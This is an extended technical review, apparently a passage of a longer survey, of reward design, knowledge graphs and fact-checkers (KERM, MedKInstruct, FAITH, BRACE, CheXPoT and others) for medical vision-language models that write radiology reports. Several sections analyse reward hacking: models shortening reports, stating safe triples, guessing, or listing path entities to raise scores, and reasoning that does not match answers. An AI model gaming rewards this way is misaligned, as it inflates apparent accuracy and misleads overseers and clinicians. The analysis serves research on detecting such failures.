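For GRPO, Liang and colleagues chose questions that the model had answered wrongly or with low confidence, then added similar ones to reach 5,000. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 86.0%. They don't report a 5,000-question run that rewarded answers alone, so the comparison that isolates the effect of the triples uses runs with 1,000 questions.

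The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, gives the share of correctly answered questions for which GPT-4o found at least some of the reasoning wrong when comparing it with the reference.

| Reward | Correct answers | Precision of reasoning | Recall of reasoning | Correct answers with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before GRPO) | 75.2% | 0.514 | 0.410 | 41% |
| Answers only | 80.5% | 0.503 | 0.410 | 48% |
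| Overlap only | 77.8% | 0.520 | 0.421 | 40% |
| Answers and overlap | 82.8% | 0.522 | 0.421 | 41% |
| Answers and precision | 80.7% | 0.540 | 0.399 | 47% |

Rewarding answers alone made the reasoning worse, which supports scoring the reasoning too. But adding the overlap reward only returned the share of flawed reasoning to its starting level, and nearly half of what the model stated in its reasoning still had no match in the reference.

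The gain in accuracy over the answer-only reward is also small. The published percentages imply about 600 test questions, so the 2.3-point gain is 14 answers and could be due to chance. The choice of training questions mattered more. With the same reward, training on 1,000 random questions gave 77.2% accuracy, compared with 82.8% for the chosen ones. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 5,000 questions raised accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 90.0% to 95.0% but left it at 70.7% on the others.

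### KERM: rewards combined with retrieved sentences

*Hallucination Mitigating for Medical Report Generation* (Zhao, Xia and Li, 2026) describes KERM, which writes full reports. KERM takes its facts from 100,000 sentences in the radiology reports of two public collections. The paper calls this a curated knowledge corpus, but the only cleaning it describes is the removal of duplicates, so the corpus is not curated in the sense used here. It is also not a graph. For each image, KERM retrieves ten sentences and keeps the five closest to the patient's history and the reason for the scan. It therefore still depends on retrieval when it writes, and its "facts" are findings from other patients.

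The reward has two parts:

*R* = 0.6 × label F1 + 0.4 × similarity

Label F1 is based on the fourteen CheXpert labels. GPT-3.5 compares the two texts for meaning and writing style and gives a similarity score from 0 to 1. Neither part uses the retrieved sentences, so an ablation can separate the effect of the knowledge from that of the rewards. These are the results on MIMIC-CXR.

| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 |
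|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (LLaVA-1.5) | 0.296 | 0.163 | 0.153 |
| Both rewards, no retrieved sentences | 0.322 | 0.253 | 0.282 |
| Retrieved sentences and label reward | 0.363 | 0.282 | 0.317 |
| Retrieved sentences and both rewards | 0.394 | 0.436 | 0.415 |

The rewards alone raised precision by 0.026, and adding the retrieved sentences raised it by another 0.072. The sentences alone also improved BLEU-4 more than the rewards alone did on a second dataset, IU-Xray. Most of KERM's improvement therefore seems to depend on the retrieved sentences. About 61% of the positive findings in KERM's reports still had no match in the reference, down from 70% for the base model.

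The label reward uses the same fourteen labels as the evaluation, which favours KERM. Even so, an earlier system in Zhao and colleagues' comparison had higher precision (0.458), though lower recall (0.348). *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.514 with label F1 as the only reward. A simple reward may therefore do at least as well as KERM's, although the two papers may calculate F1 differently.

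### MedKInstruct: questions and rewards from graph paths

*MedKInstruct* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph of general medical knowledge that also stores an image for each entity. It matches the organ and disease in an image's caption to the graph and follows the graph's edges to build a path, such as from the chest to the lung, a lung mass and chest pain. GPT-4o then writes a question that requires the path, such as what symptom the disease in the image causes. Other questions ask about a disease that looks similar to the one in the image, and their correct answer is "no".

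The model learns from these questions by imitation and then by GRPO, with up to 3.5 points of reward per answer:

- 1 point if the key answer appears in the final answer
- up to 1 point for the share of the path's entities that appear anywhere in the output
- 1 more point if all of them appear
- 0.5 points for the correct format

The table shows the contribution of each part for HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B. The scores average accuracy on yes-or-no questions with recall on open questions.

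| Version | Slake | VQA-RAD |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 71.52 | 69.29 |
| Imitation only, no GRPO | 70.06 | 66.42 |
| GRPO without the two path rewards | 69.43 | 66.71 |
| No graph when writing the questions | 65.53 | 63.94 |

Of the three systems, this one most clearly separates the effect of graph knowledge from the effect of extra training. GRPO without the path rewards did no better overall than imitation alone, while adding the path rewards raised scores by 2.1 and 2.6 points. On yes-or-no questions, that amounts to 11 more correct answers on Slake and 9 on VQA-RAD. The graph seems to help more when it is used to write the questions, because leaving it out of that step lowered scores by 5 to 6 points, though that version presumably had no path rewards either.

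The questions about similar diseases are relevant to invented findings because they train the model to say "no". Removing them lowered the scores by more than 1.6 points, and questions about randomly chosen diseases hardly helped. But Wu, Jin and colleagues did not measure unsupported claims. Slake is also a favourable test because its entities align with the graph.

### Agreement with a text is not a check of the image

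The programs that calculate these rewards never receive the image. In CheXPO-v2 and KERM, the reference comes from the patient's own report, so the reward depends indirectly on patient evidence. In MedKInstruct, this indirect link is through a caption. A model that correctly guesses a finding from the wording of the question gets the same reward as one that detects it in the image.

Training can make such guessing more common. *Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) tested models trained with rewards for correct answers, without a graph. Training on questions with images raised accuracy from 56.5% to 58.8%, but the share of answers that changed when the researchers swapped the image fell from 48.2% to 39.8%. With a plain grey image, the models still got 44–53% of the questions from Slake and VQA-RAD right, compared with 54–63% with the real images. Higher scores on these two sets,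 which MedKInstruct also uses, are therefore weak evidence of better image reading. The papers on CheXPO-v2, KERM and MedKInstruct report no tests with swapped images.

A reward can also depend directly on the image. In *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026) trained a model called CORAL with a reward that added 0.5 points if its answer changed when the image was swapped for a similar one with a different correct answer. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 63.3%, and the share of questions that the model got wrong with the real image but right with a scrambled one fell from 14.0% to 6.0%. However, CORAL kept the same answer for 69.8% of scrambled images, up from 51.8% before training, so it had not simply become more responsive to the image. Some of its training and test questions came from the same benchmarks.

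### Earning the reward with fewer or safer triples

A model can raise a graph-based reward by writing shorter reports. Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* with RadVLM, a model that writes chest radiograph reports. When they used RadGraph F1 as the only reward, the average report shrank from 207 to 93 characters. RadGraph F1 rose slightly, from 0.190 to 0.201, but CheXbert F1 fell from 0.490 to 0.341. A composite reward that combined RadGraph F1 with three other measures raised RadGraph F1 to 0.258 and CheXbert F1 to 0.570, with reports averaging 171 characters.

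Text can also get a high RadGraph F1 without making sense. *REVA-PO* (Guo, Tahir and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which a string of repeated medical words scores 0.750, while a readable and accurate report scores 0.500. In the paper's training runs, rewarding RadGraph F1 barely changed the precision of disease labels (from 0.526 to 0.529), while rewarding BLEU-4 instead raised it to 0.569.

CheXPO-v2's overlap reward gives the model little incentive to say less, because missing triples lower the reward. After GRPO, recall was slightly higher and the reasoning was a little longer. When Liang and colleagues rewarded precision instead, precision rose and recall fell.

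The overlap reward has the opposite weakness, because it can encourage the model to guess. Suppose the two texts share 3 of 10 distinct triples, an overlap of 0.30. If the model adds another triple, the overlap rises to 4/10, or 0.40, if that triple is in the reference, but falls only to 3/11, or 0.27, if it is not. Adding a triple therefore raises the expected reward whenever the triple has more than about a 21% chance of being in the reference. Under a precision reward with half of the model's triples correct, the chance would have to exceed 50%. *Precision Recall Controllable Radiology Report Generation* (2026) provides a setting that lets users adjust the trade-off between precision and recall when the model writes.

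A model can also gain by stating safe triples. Liang and colleagues list how often the model missed common triples before and after training. The miss rate for "effusions – located at – pleural" fell only from 90% to 88%, while the rate for "x-ray – located at – chest", which is true of every image in the collection, fell from 80% to 71%. They did not calculate how much of the total gain came from such uninformative triples.

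MedKInstruct's path reward is easier to exploit. It counts the names of entities without checking the relations between them or penalising extra entities. An answer that names every entity on the path but reaches the wrong conclusion can earn 2.5 points, while a correct answer that names none of them earns 1.5. Recall on open questions doesn't penalise extra terms either, so the evaluation could fail to detect a model that adds them.

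A curated graph doesn't remove the problem. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Lung-R1*, trained a text-only model to diagnose lung disease from patient records, with rewards from a graph of 164,308 edges that clinicians had reviewed. One part of the reward is

graph reward = (supported claims + 0.5 × partly supported claims) / all claims

A response with a single safe claim scores 1, which is higher than the 0.9 for a response with nine supported claims out of ten. A separate reward for the correct diagnosis limits how much the model can gain by making only safe claims, but it doesn't reward a complete account of the evidence.

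### What traceability loses when facts enter the weights

When a system puts triples in the prompt, a reader can at least list the facts that the model received. Lung-R1 and MedKInstruct use their graphs only in training, so readers have no such list. Each training example changes the model's weights slightly, and no record connects a sentence the model later generates to a particular triple, its source or its date. If a guideline changes, the developers can correct the graph in minutes, but the model will keep reflecting the old fact until they retrain it.

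A model's written reasoning is not a substitute for provenance. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) cites experiments on text-only models whose written reasoning did not necessarily reflect how they reached their answers. Similarly, in 38–43% of responses from the models in *Beyond Accuracy*, the reasoning described something visible, but the final answer stayed the same when the image was replaced. A reward for matching triples could make such reasoning more convincing without showing more accurately where the answer came from.

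Rewards can instead train a model to look up facts. In *Proactive Reasoning-with-Retrieval Framework for Medical Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), the model can query an external medical knowledge base while it reasons. Training rewards correct answers, queries that fit both the question and the image, and retrieved material that raises the model's confidence in the correct answer. Because the facts stay outside the model's weights, a system could save each query and the retrieved passage for a reader to check.

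## Checking a finished report against a graph, a reference text or the image

A program can also check a report after the model has written it. Such a checker works on text from any model, and it can record the evidence it used for each claim. Most checkers follow the same steps:

1. Split the text into single claims, often written as triples.
2. Find evidence for each claim in a graph, a document or the image.
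3. Score how well the evidence supports the claim.
4. Flag, delete or rewrite the claims that score too low.

How a checker splits a report into claims matters as much as how it scores them. "Small left effusion, probably due to heart failure" contains separate claims about presence, size, side and cause, and a checker that extracts only the first can't detect errors in the others. Systems also differ in what they do after scoring. In *CogRad* (2026), one program scores each sentence against the image, and another regenerates the report up to two times.

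The evidence used in step 2 determines which errors a checker can find. *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that text can agree with medical knowledge and still contain phrases unrelated to the image.

### FAITH: scoring claims by paths through UMLS

*Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents FAITH, which checks answers to medical questions against a graph. FAITH uses GPT-4o to turn each answer into triples, then matches the entities to UMLS concepts and finds the shortest path between each pair. It takes only text as input, with no image or patient record.

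The score of a claim is

score = *S* / (*c*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub> + … )

*S* is the average similarity between the relations on the path and the relation in the claim. Each edge adds a penalty *c*, which is 1/*u* for the last edge and *e*<sup>100 × PR</sup>/*u* for every earlier one. Here *u* measures how closely the edge's relation is associated with the claim's relation in the graph, and PR (PageRank) measures how well connected the entity at the end of the edge is.

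Paths through general entities score lower than paths through obscure ones. If *S* and *u* are both 1, a direct edge scores 1 and a path through one obscure entity scores about 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. A path through one very general entity, with a PageRank of 0.01, scores 1/(2.7 + 1) = 0.27.

Scores range from −1 to 1, and FAITH treats a negative score as a contradiction. The sign depends on *S*, which compares relations as vectors. This could be a weakness because terms such as "indication" and "contraindication" occur in similar contexts and may have similar vectors despite their opposite meanings.

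Twenty clinicians in the UK rated answers to 16 questions. The answers came from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and an official source, so there were at most 48. FAITH's scores correlated with the clinicians' ratings at 0.696, compared with 0.081 for BLEU-4. The clinicians rated the official answers highest and Llama 3.1's lowest, so some of the correlation may reflect this general difference in quality rather than FAITH's detection of particular errors.

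FAITH was less accurate at finding the error itself. When clinicians marked the most incorrect claim in an answer, FAITH identified it with a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.59. The marked claim was among FAITH's five lowest-scoring claims in 83.6% of cases, but that is easy to achieve in an answer with few claims.

FAITH labels a claim "unverifiable" and leaves it out of the score if it can't match the claim's entities to UMLS. This avoids counting missing knowledge as an error, but a claim about an invented condition doesn't lower the score either. Results also depended on the graph's quality, getting worse when the researchers deleted 20% of the nodes or added 20% false edges.

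FAITH could check the inferences in a radiology report, but not whether the patient has a finding. Nearly half of the worst errors it identified in GPT-4o's answers concerned the features of diseases, especially where the model inferred a disease from a patient's signs. The impression of a radiology report often contains inferences of this kind.

### MedRAGChecker: a graph that can overrule the text

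*MedRAGChecker* checks text-only answers against both retrieved passages and a graph. One model estimates the probability that the passages support a claim, and another program scores how plausible the claim is according to the graph. The system normally uses only the first number. It brings in the graph when the text probability is above 0.7 and the graph score is below 0.3, and combines them as

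logit(*P*) = *β* × logit(text) + (1 − *β*) × logit(graph)

where logit(*p*) = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) and *β* is the weight of the text.

The paper's example is the claim that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections. The retrieved passages didn't mention Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous reaction, so the text probability was 0.93. The graph score was 0.05, and the combined score of 0.18 led the system to reject the claim. These numbers imply a *β* of about 0.26, which gives the graph almost three times the weight of the text.

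Under this rule, the graph can only lower a claim's score. A low graph score doesn't show that the claim is false, because the graph may be missing an edge. The researchers did not test the rule with DRKG, a graph that concentrates on drugs and genes, because most scores fell below 0.3 and the rule would have applied almost everywhere.

The graph was most useful for claims about drugs. Among claims whose verdict it changed, it corrected 72% of those about side effects and 68% of those about treatments, but only 51% of those about genes and diseases. It made 23% of the verdicts on general lifestyle claims worse. The paper also reports that people agreed with the combined verdict on 69.8% of the changed claims and with the text-only verdict on 63.4%. These figures probably include other claims, because the agreement rates for two opposite verdicts on the same claims can't add up to more than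 100%. Radiology reports contain few claims about drugs, so the benefit there would probably be smaller.

### CuraView: a graph of one patient's record

*CuraView* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) checks hospital discharge summaries against a separate graph for each patient, built from diagnoses, drugs, laboratory values, vital signs and radiologists' reports. The graph contains patient evidence and no general medical knowledge. The system uses the text of radiology reports but not the images.

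For each sentence, the system retrieves the 20 most relevant entities and their neighbours. A language model then grades the evidence:

- E1: the record explicitly supports the sentence
- E2: the support is indirect, such as a diabetes drug for a claim of diabetes
- E3: the record doesn't support the sentence
- E4: the record contradicts the sentence

The test used 1,103 sentences from 50 patients, with errors that a language model had inserted. A version of Qwen3-14B trained for the task found 90.9% of the contradictions, with a precision of 76.5% and an F1 of 0.831. Without this training, the model's F1 was 0.554.

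Ye and colleagues' figures suggest that the graph contributes less to CuraView's advantage than they claim. They compare CuraView's F1 of 0.831 with 0.639 for a method that retrieves ordinary text from the same records, but that method used a different language model, Qwen3-Plus. When CuraView also used Qwen3-Plus and counted both unsupported and contradicted sentences, its F1 was 0.658, so in this fairer comparison organising the record as a graph added only about 0.02.

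The inserted errors also differ from those a model makes on its own. Ye and colleagues ran CuraView on 154 sentences written by Meditron-7B, a medical language model. CuraView flagged 45 and classified 38 of those as invented facts, the type it had been worst at identifying in the main test (F1 of 0.111). No physician checked the flags, so they don't show how often Meditron-7B invents facts.

In one case, CuraView missed the change from "chest pain" to "severe chest pain" because the record had no measure of severity. In another, it flagged a true statement about intravenous fluids because nobody had entered the treatment as a procedure.

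### BRACE: checking the patient's report and the citation together

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues designed BRACE to train verifiers, programs that receive a radiologist's report, a cited passage and a statement about the patient. The passages come from Radiopaedia articles, not a graph, and the verifiers don't receive the image.

As in the cardiomegaly example, a citation can support a statement that is false for the patient. BRACE therefore labels a statement as supported only if the report agrees with it and the citation supports it. For the statement "pleural effusion is present", the training examples look like this:

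| Radiologist's report | Cited sentence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion | Describes an effusion | Supported |
| No effusion | The same sentence | Contradicted by the report |
| Effusion | Does not show that an effusion is present | Not supported by the citation |

A verifier can therefore distinguish the first example from the second only by using the report, and from the third only by using the citation. Similar examples use the statement "pleural effusion is absent".

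To build the training examples, CheXbert labelled seven findings in MIMIC-CXR reports, and two language models looked for Radiopaedia sentences that showed a finding to be present or absent. The two models agreed that a sentence did this for only 94 of 1,646 sentence-finding pairs, so a third model wrote more sentences in the same style. This produced 27,368 training examples.

The researchers tested 42 verifiers on five public collections, four from the United States and one from Spain. Eleven were trained on the full set of BRACE examples, and others on reduced versions of it. Seven were existing public checkers, and five were zero-shot language models, which had no training for the task. They also tested a simple word-frequency program without giving it the report.

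Earlier tests of verifiers replace or remove the citation and measure whether performance falls. The word-frequency program passed these tests too, so they can't show whether a verifier uses the report. A better test compares pairs of examples that differ only in the report. On MIMIC-CXR, verifiers trained with BRACE scored the supported example higher in 90–93% of pairs. Verifiers trained without contradicted examples did so in 50–59%, where 50% is chance. On the other four collections, verifiers trained with BRACE did so in 67–98% of pairs.

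The next test used ReXErr, a set of radiology report sentences into which a language model had inserted errors. The researchers set each verifier's threshold to accept 90% of the supported test examples. The table shows the average share of unsupported statements that each group of verifiers accepted, or the range if the paper gives no average.

| Verifiers | Report contradicts the statement | Report agrees, but the citation does not support the statement |
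|---|---|---|
| Trained with BRACE | 0.239 | 0.169 |
| Trained without contradicted examples | 0.830 | – |
| Zero-shot language models | 0.226–0.383 | 0.830 |

The two figures of 0.830 reflect different failures. Verifiers trained without contradicted examples made little use of the report, while the zero-shot models used the report but often not the citation. Training the same model, Qwen3-8B, with BRACE reduced its acceptance rate for statements whose citations didn't support them from 0.878 to 0.123, so differences between models don't explain the whole effect.

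Errors by real report generators were harder to catch. Six vision-language models wrote statements about Open-I radiographs, and verifiers trained with BRACE accepted between 27.3% and 57.8% of the statements that the report contradicted.

A verifier that rejects bad citations also flags correct statements when the system retrieves no support for them. For 1,444 of the 1,845 ReXErr statements that agreed with the report, neither of the two retrieved sentences supported the statement, so a strict verifier would flag most of the correct statements. Some verifiers also rejected good citations that they hadn't seen in training. They accepted between 14% and 71% of the supported examples when the supporting sentences came from new Radiopaedia articles.

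### What the radiologists confirmed

Two radiologists checked samples of the labels. They agreed closely with each other on whether a report described a finding as present or absent (Cohen's kappa 0.952), and almost as closely with BRACE's labels (0.927 and 0.910).

The citation labels are less certain. The radiologists' agreement on what a sentence supported was only 0.569. Both radiologists confirmed 75.3% of the sampled sentences written by the language model, but only 18.9% of the sampled combinations from the small sets of Radiopaedia sentences used for training. When the researchers reset the thresholds using only confirmed sentences, the trained verifiers still rejected most statements whose citations did not support them. So the main contrast with zero-shot models holds, but the exact rates depend on doubtful labels.

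BRACE also treats a finding as absent when the radiologist's impression doesn't mention it. Verifiers accepted 24–73% of the contradicted MIMIC-CXR examples that depended on this assumption, compared with 2–11% when the impression stated the finding outright. Because a verifier needs a radiologist's report, it can't check a draft before anyone has read the image, but it could check later statements about the patient, such as answers to a doctor's questions.

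### CheXPoT: checking the report against the image

CheXPoT (Guo, Ansari and Youssef, 2026) checks a draft report against predictions from the radiograph, without using a radiologist's report or a graph of medical knowledge. RadGraph and a language model split the draft into claims. An image classifier predicts the fourteen CheXpert labels from the radiograph and gives a representative point for each. A second language model writes code that compares the claims with these predictions, and another model corrects the draft.

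The researchers tested it on reports that MedGemma-4B wrote for 4,145 images. The counts below are approximate, calculated from the published precision and recall, with labels from the radiologists' reports as the reference.

| Finding | True findings reported, before and after | False findings reported, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | 250 → 196 | 1,340 → 350 |
| Pleural effusion | 196 → 99 | 920 → 160 |
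| Cardiomegaly | 100 → 66 | 720 → 220 |
| Edema | 47 → 29 | 370 → 60 |
| Pneumothorax | 32 → 15 | 340 → 30 |

CheXPoT removed most of the false findings, but also about half of the true effusions and pneumothoraces. A pneumothorax can be an emergency, so flagging doubtful findings for a radiologist would be safer than deleting them.

The overall results do not show this loss. Overall precision rose from 0.192 to 0.468 and recall from 0.285 to 0.524, largely because the system became better at recognising normal images. "No finding" accounts for 3,210 of the 5,852 positive labels, and its recall rose from 0.145 to 0.672. For the twelve abnormality labels alone, precision rose from about 0.12 to 0.25, but recall fell from about 0.33 to 0.21.

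Correction can remove more true findings from a draft that contains more of them. MAIRA-2's reports included 78.6% of the effusions before correction and 37.6% afterwards, although precision for effusion rose from 0.151 to 0.310.

The check can cover only the classifier's fourteen labels. In the paper's worked example, the draft mentions a right-sided chest tube, but the code can't answer questions about it because the only relevant label is "support devices". The points meant to locate findings also look unreliable, because eight of the labels, including fracture and atelectasis, have the same point near a corner of the image. Guo and colleagues used CheXbert to score the results and had no radiologist review them.

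### Covering part of the image to test a claim

CoEV, another checker that uses the image, tests whether a claim depends on what the image shows. In *Hallucination Detection and Correction in Medical VLMs via Counter-Evidence Verification*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) used a separate model to locate the region for each reported finding, blacked out that region, and had the original model write again. If the finding is still in the new text, CoEV treats it as unsupported by the image.

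A claim can pass the covering test and still be false. If a model mistakes a normal shadow for an effusion, covering the shadow may make the claim disappear, and CoEV would then count the claim as based on the image. CoEV therefore also checks whether the claim is factually correct. On MIMIC-CXR, correcting reports with the covering test alone raised precision from 0.523 to 0.631, the factual check alone raised it to 0.747, and both together raised it to 0.775.

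CoEV was still weak at detecting errors in reports. Its AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.65 across four models and two collections.

### What each checker can catch

| Checker | Evidence it uses | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAITH | UMLS | False statements about medicine in general | Plausible findings that the patient doesn't have |
| MedRAGChecker | Retrieved passages and a medical graph | False general statements, especially about drugs | The same |
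| CuraView | Graph of the patient's record | Conflicts with the record | Faulty medical reasoning, details that nobody recorded |
| Verifiers trained with BRACE | Radiologist's report and Radiopaedia | False statements about seven findings, citations that don't support them | Wrong location or severity, errors in the radiologist's report |
| CheXPoT | Image, through a classifier | Invented findings within its labels | Findings outside the labels, classifier errors |
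| CoEV | Image with a region covered | Findings that don't depend on the image | Normal features mistaken for disease |

If a model writes "pleural effusion, suggesting heart failure" about a normal radiograph, FAITH could accept the link between effusion and heart failure, while CheXPoT could remove the effusion from the report. If the effusion is real but the model writes that it proves heart failure, CheXPoT could confirm the effusion without detecting the faulty inference.

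A system that combined an image check with a graph check would have to require each claim to pass both, as BRACE does with the report and the citation, instead of accepting a claim that passes either one, as HalluciGuard-Eye does. Requiring both would also reject more true claims, because either check could be wrong. None of the systems in the table combines a curated medical graph with a check of the image.

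## What triples leave out of clinical prose

Splitting a report into triples can lose part of its meaning. A radiologist might write, "Small left effusion, slightly larger than before, possibly from heart failure, although pneumonia cannot be excluded." This sentence describes a finding, compares it with an earlier scan, suggests a cause and does not rule out another.

### One sentence as triples

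A general medical graph can link heart failure and pneumonia to effusion, but it can't record anything about this patient. A graph built from the individual report, like those RadGraph produces, keeps more of what the report says. The table shows plausible triples in RadGraph's style.

| Words in the report | Triples and labels | What the triples omit |
|---|---|---|
| "Small left effusion" | small – modify – effusion; effusion – located at – left | Little, though "small" is not a measurement |
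| "slightly larger than before" | slightly – modify – larger; larger – modify – effusion | Which earlier scan, its date, and the size of the effusion then |
| "possibly from heart failure" | effusion – suggestive of – heart failure (uncertain) | How likely heart failure is |
| "although pneumonia cannot be excluded" | pneumonia (uncertain) | That pneumonia is a rival explanation for the same effusion, and the less likely one |

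The last two rows distort the sentence as well as shortening it, because heart failure and pneumonia get the same label and so look equally likely. The triples keep size and side, but a system often drops them in the next step, when it links the finding to a general concept. The UMLS concept for pleural effusion has no side or size, so a system that looks it up retrieves the same facts for a trace of fluid as for a litre.

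A graph can also record a date, severity and certainty for each statement. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (Rabaey, Moon and colleagues, 2025) uses a dataset of this kind called Lunguage, which breaks 1,473 chest radiograph reports into 14,049 findings with attributes such as location and severity. It also marks each finding as present or absent and as definite or tentative. However, a program then has more to extract and can get each extra attribute wrong.

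Negation is the most dangerous attribute to lose. Of the 897 definite statements about pneumothorax in Lunguage, 854 (95%) say there is none. For pneumonia, the share is 86%. A program that dropped the negation would turn nearly all of these statements into false findings.

### Degrees of doubt

About 15% of the findings in Lunguage are tentative, including nearly half of those for pneumonia (214 of 439). A single label for all tentative findings hides large differences, because "most likely pneumonia" and "pneumonia less likely" can lead to different treatment.

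Rabaey and colleagues replaced the label with a probability. They used four language models to judge which of two sentences expressed more certainty, and a rating program designed for competitive games to turn the results into a ranking of 42 hedging phrases. Two radiologists set the ends of the scale, at 0.17 for "less likely" and 0.84 for "most likely", and a formula calculated the remaining values. The probabilities for tentative mentions of pneumonia ranged from 0.10 to 0.87.

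These numbers are rough. Six doctors each judged 50 pairs of phrases and agreed with the ranking on 66–86% of them. The numbers measure how confident the wording sounds, not how likely the patient is to have pneumonia.

Scoring programs often discard the doubt by counting an uncertain finding as either present or absent. *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (2026) points out that counting it as absent is a choice, not a neutral default, and finds that such choices affected the benchmark's results. It calls mismatches between labels "discordance" instead of "hallucination" because comparing two reports doesn't show what is in the image.

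Training can also distort how a model hedges. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *UR2-MLLM*, trained a vision-language model to look again at part of a chest radiograph whenever it was unsure. They created training examples by having a language model rewrite sentences so that each contained a hedge from a fixed list. The trained model used "appears" 8.11 times per thousand words, compared with 2.03 for radiologists, and "suggestive of" 4.74 times, compared with 0.49. Part of the gap may come from counting the model's written reasoning along with its reports, but a reader still learns little from a hedge that the model uses almost everywhere.

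### True steps to a wrong conclusion

A knowledge graph can show that heart failure causes effusions, but not that it caused a particular patient's effusion. That conclusion also depends on how common heart failure is among similar patients, what else could cause the effusion, and the patient's other findings.

A made-up example shows how much these matter. In an emergency department, 20% of patients have heart failure, 10% have pneumonia and 70% have neither. For simplicity, nobody has both. A small left effusion appears in 30% of patients with heart failure, 30% of those with pneumonia and 4% of the rest. The probability that a patient with such an effusion has heart failure is

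(0.20 × 0.30) / (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.04) = 0.060 / 0.118 = 51%

Now suppose fever occurs in 5% of patients with heart failure, 70% of those with pneumonia and 10% of the rest, whether or not they have an effusion. The table also includes a cardiac ward, where 60% of patients have heart failure, 2% have pneumonia and 38% have neither.

| Patient with a small left effusion | Heart failure | Pneumonia | Neither |
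|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department, fever not considered | 51% | 25% | 24% |
| Emergency department, with fever | 11% | 78% | 10% |
| Cardiac ward, fever not considered | 89% | 3% | 8% |
| Cardiac ward, with fever | 61% | 29% | 10% |

The triples about heart failure and pneumonia are the same in every row. The radiologist's sentence fits the first row well, but in the second, pneumonia is seven times as likely as heart failure. A checker that tested only for a link between effusion and heart failure would accept the diagnosis in all four rows.

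A builder could store the 30% on the edge between heart failure and effusion. The calculation would still need the base rate of each disease and the same figures for every competing cause, so a single path isn't enough. The model tested with MM-KG also became less accurate as the number of steps in a path grew.

Rabaey and colleagues encountered a related limit when they built a small curated graph for 14 common diagnoses. Its edges run from a diagnosis, such as heart failure, to the findings that experts expect in more than 80% of cases, such as an enlarged heart. They used the graph to add 4,761 findings that the radiologists had not written down. Each added finding gets the same probability as its diagnosis, so "possibly heart failure" adds a possible enlarged heart, whatever the image shows. The edges can't be used when a diagnosis is ruled out, because "no pneumonia" doesn't imply "no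 opacity". Rabaey and colleagues acknowledge that the graph can't represent findings that together change a diagnosis, and suggest a Bayesian network, which performs calculations like the one above.

### Comparisons with scans the model never received

A phrase like "slightly larger than before" compares an image with an earlier scan. Models often write such phrases after seeing only one image, because they are so common in radiologists' reports. *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of MIMIC-CXR in which more than 76% of the reports referred to earlier examinations. A graph of the patient's own record could correct this error if it included dates, but a general medical graph can't, because it doesn't record which patients have had a scan before.

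In *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) used MedGemma-4B to measure the problem. They trained one version on images alone and another on images plus the reason for the scan, the imaging technique and any earlier studies. They then tested both without the extra information and searched the output for 33 words and phrases such as "unchanged" and "new".

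| Section of the report | Trained on images alone | Trained with clinical context |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 22.9% contained such wording | 10.7% |
| Impression | 43.8% | 25.8% |

The second version had presumably learned to associate comparisons with earlier scans. Its F1 for findings on the main test set was about the same as the first version's (40.6 against 40.2), so it didn't gain its advantage by missing more disease. The word search probably overstates both versions' rates because it counts words like "increased", which Park and colleagues note doesn't always imply a comparison, as in "increased lung markings".

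Li and colleagues instead changed the model's internal state while it generated a report, without retraining it. They took pairs of reports that differed only in whether they mentioned earlier scans and recorded the difference in the model's internal vectors. A language model sorted the differences by type, such as "improved" or "worsened". They averaged across the types to try to isolate a direction that represented comparison in general, then shifted the model's internal state away from that direction.

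On MIMIC-CXR, this reduced sentences with comparison wording from 0.22 to 0.16 per report for BiomedGPT, the study's main model, and raised its F1 for disease labels from 0.224 to 0.321. It had no effect on LLaVA-Med. Li and colleagues attribute this to how LLaVA-Med combines images and text, but its reports already contained almost no comparison words.

Their example reports show what the label score can miss:

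- In one case, the radiologist wrote that infection "cannot be excluded". Neither the original nor the corrected output mentioned infection, but the score rose from 0.84 to 0.87 after correction. The scoring program counted uncertain findings as absent, so leaving this one out cost nothing.
- In another, both outputs missed a mass near the root of the right lung that the radiologist considered suspicious for cancer. The score rose from 0.84 to 0.88.
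- In a third, both missed free air in the abdomen, which can be an emergency. The corrected output also lost the pulmonary edema, a true finding that the original had described as worsening. The score rose from 0.84 to 0.85.

Comparisons are worth keeping when an earlier scan exists, because a growing effusion may matter more than a stable one, but the model then needs the earlier image. Zhang and colleagues found that adding only the comparison section of the radiologist's report to the prompt made the generated text less similar to the reference. They suggest that the model couldn't check those statements against a single image.

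### Written reasoning that does not match the report

A model's written reasoning can also be inconsistent with its report. Chen and colleagues present one case as a success because the final report closely matches the radiologist's. In the reasoning, however, the model describes a small mass on the left side that "appears to be consistent with a tumor". After looking at the left lung again, it writes that the findings are not consistent with a tumour, and then that they raise concern for lung cancer. Neither report mentions a mass.

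If a program turned this reasoning into triples, it could find a valid link between a mass and lung cancer. It would also need to detect that the model had just rejected the tumour and that the conclusion was not in the report. A doctor who read the reasoning to check the report might order tests for a mass that nobody else had seen.

The case may not be unusual. GPT-4o rated the faithfulness of the reasoning in 50 of the model's outputs on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 2.26. CheXPO-v2, too, often paired correct answers with flawed reasoning.

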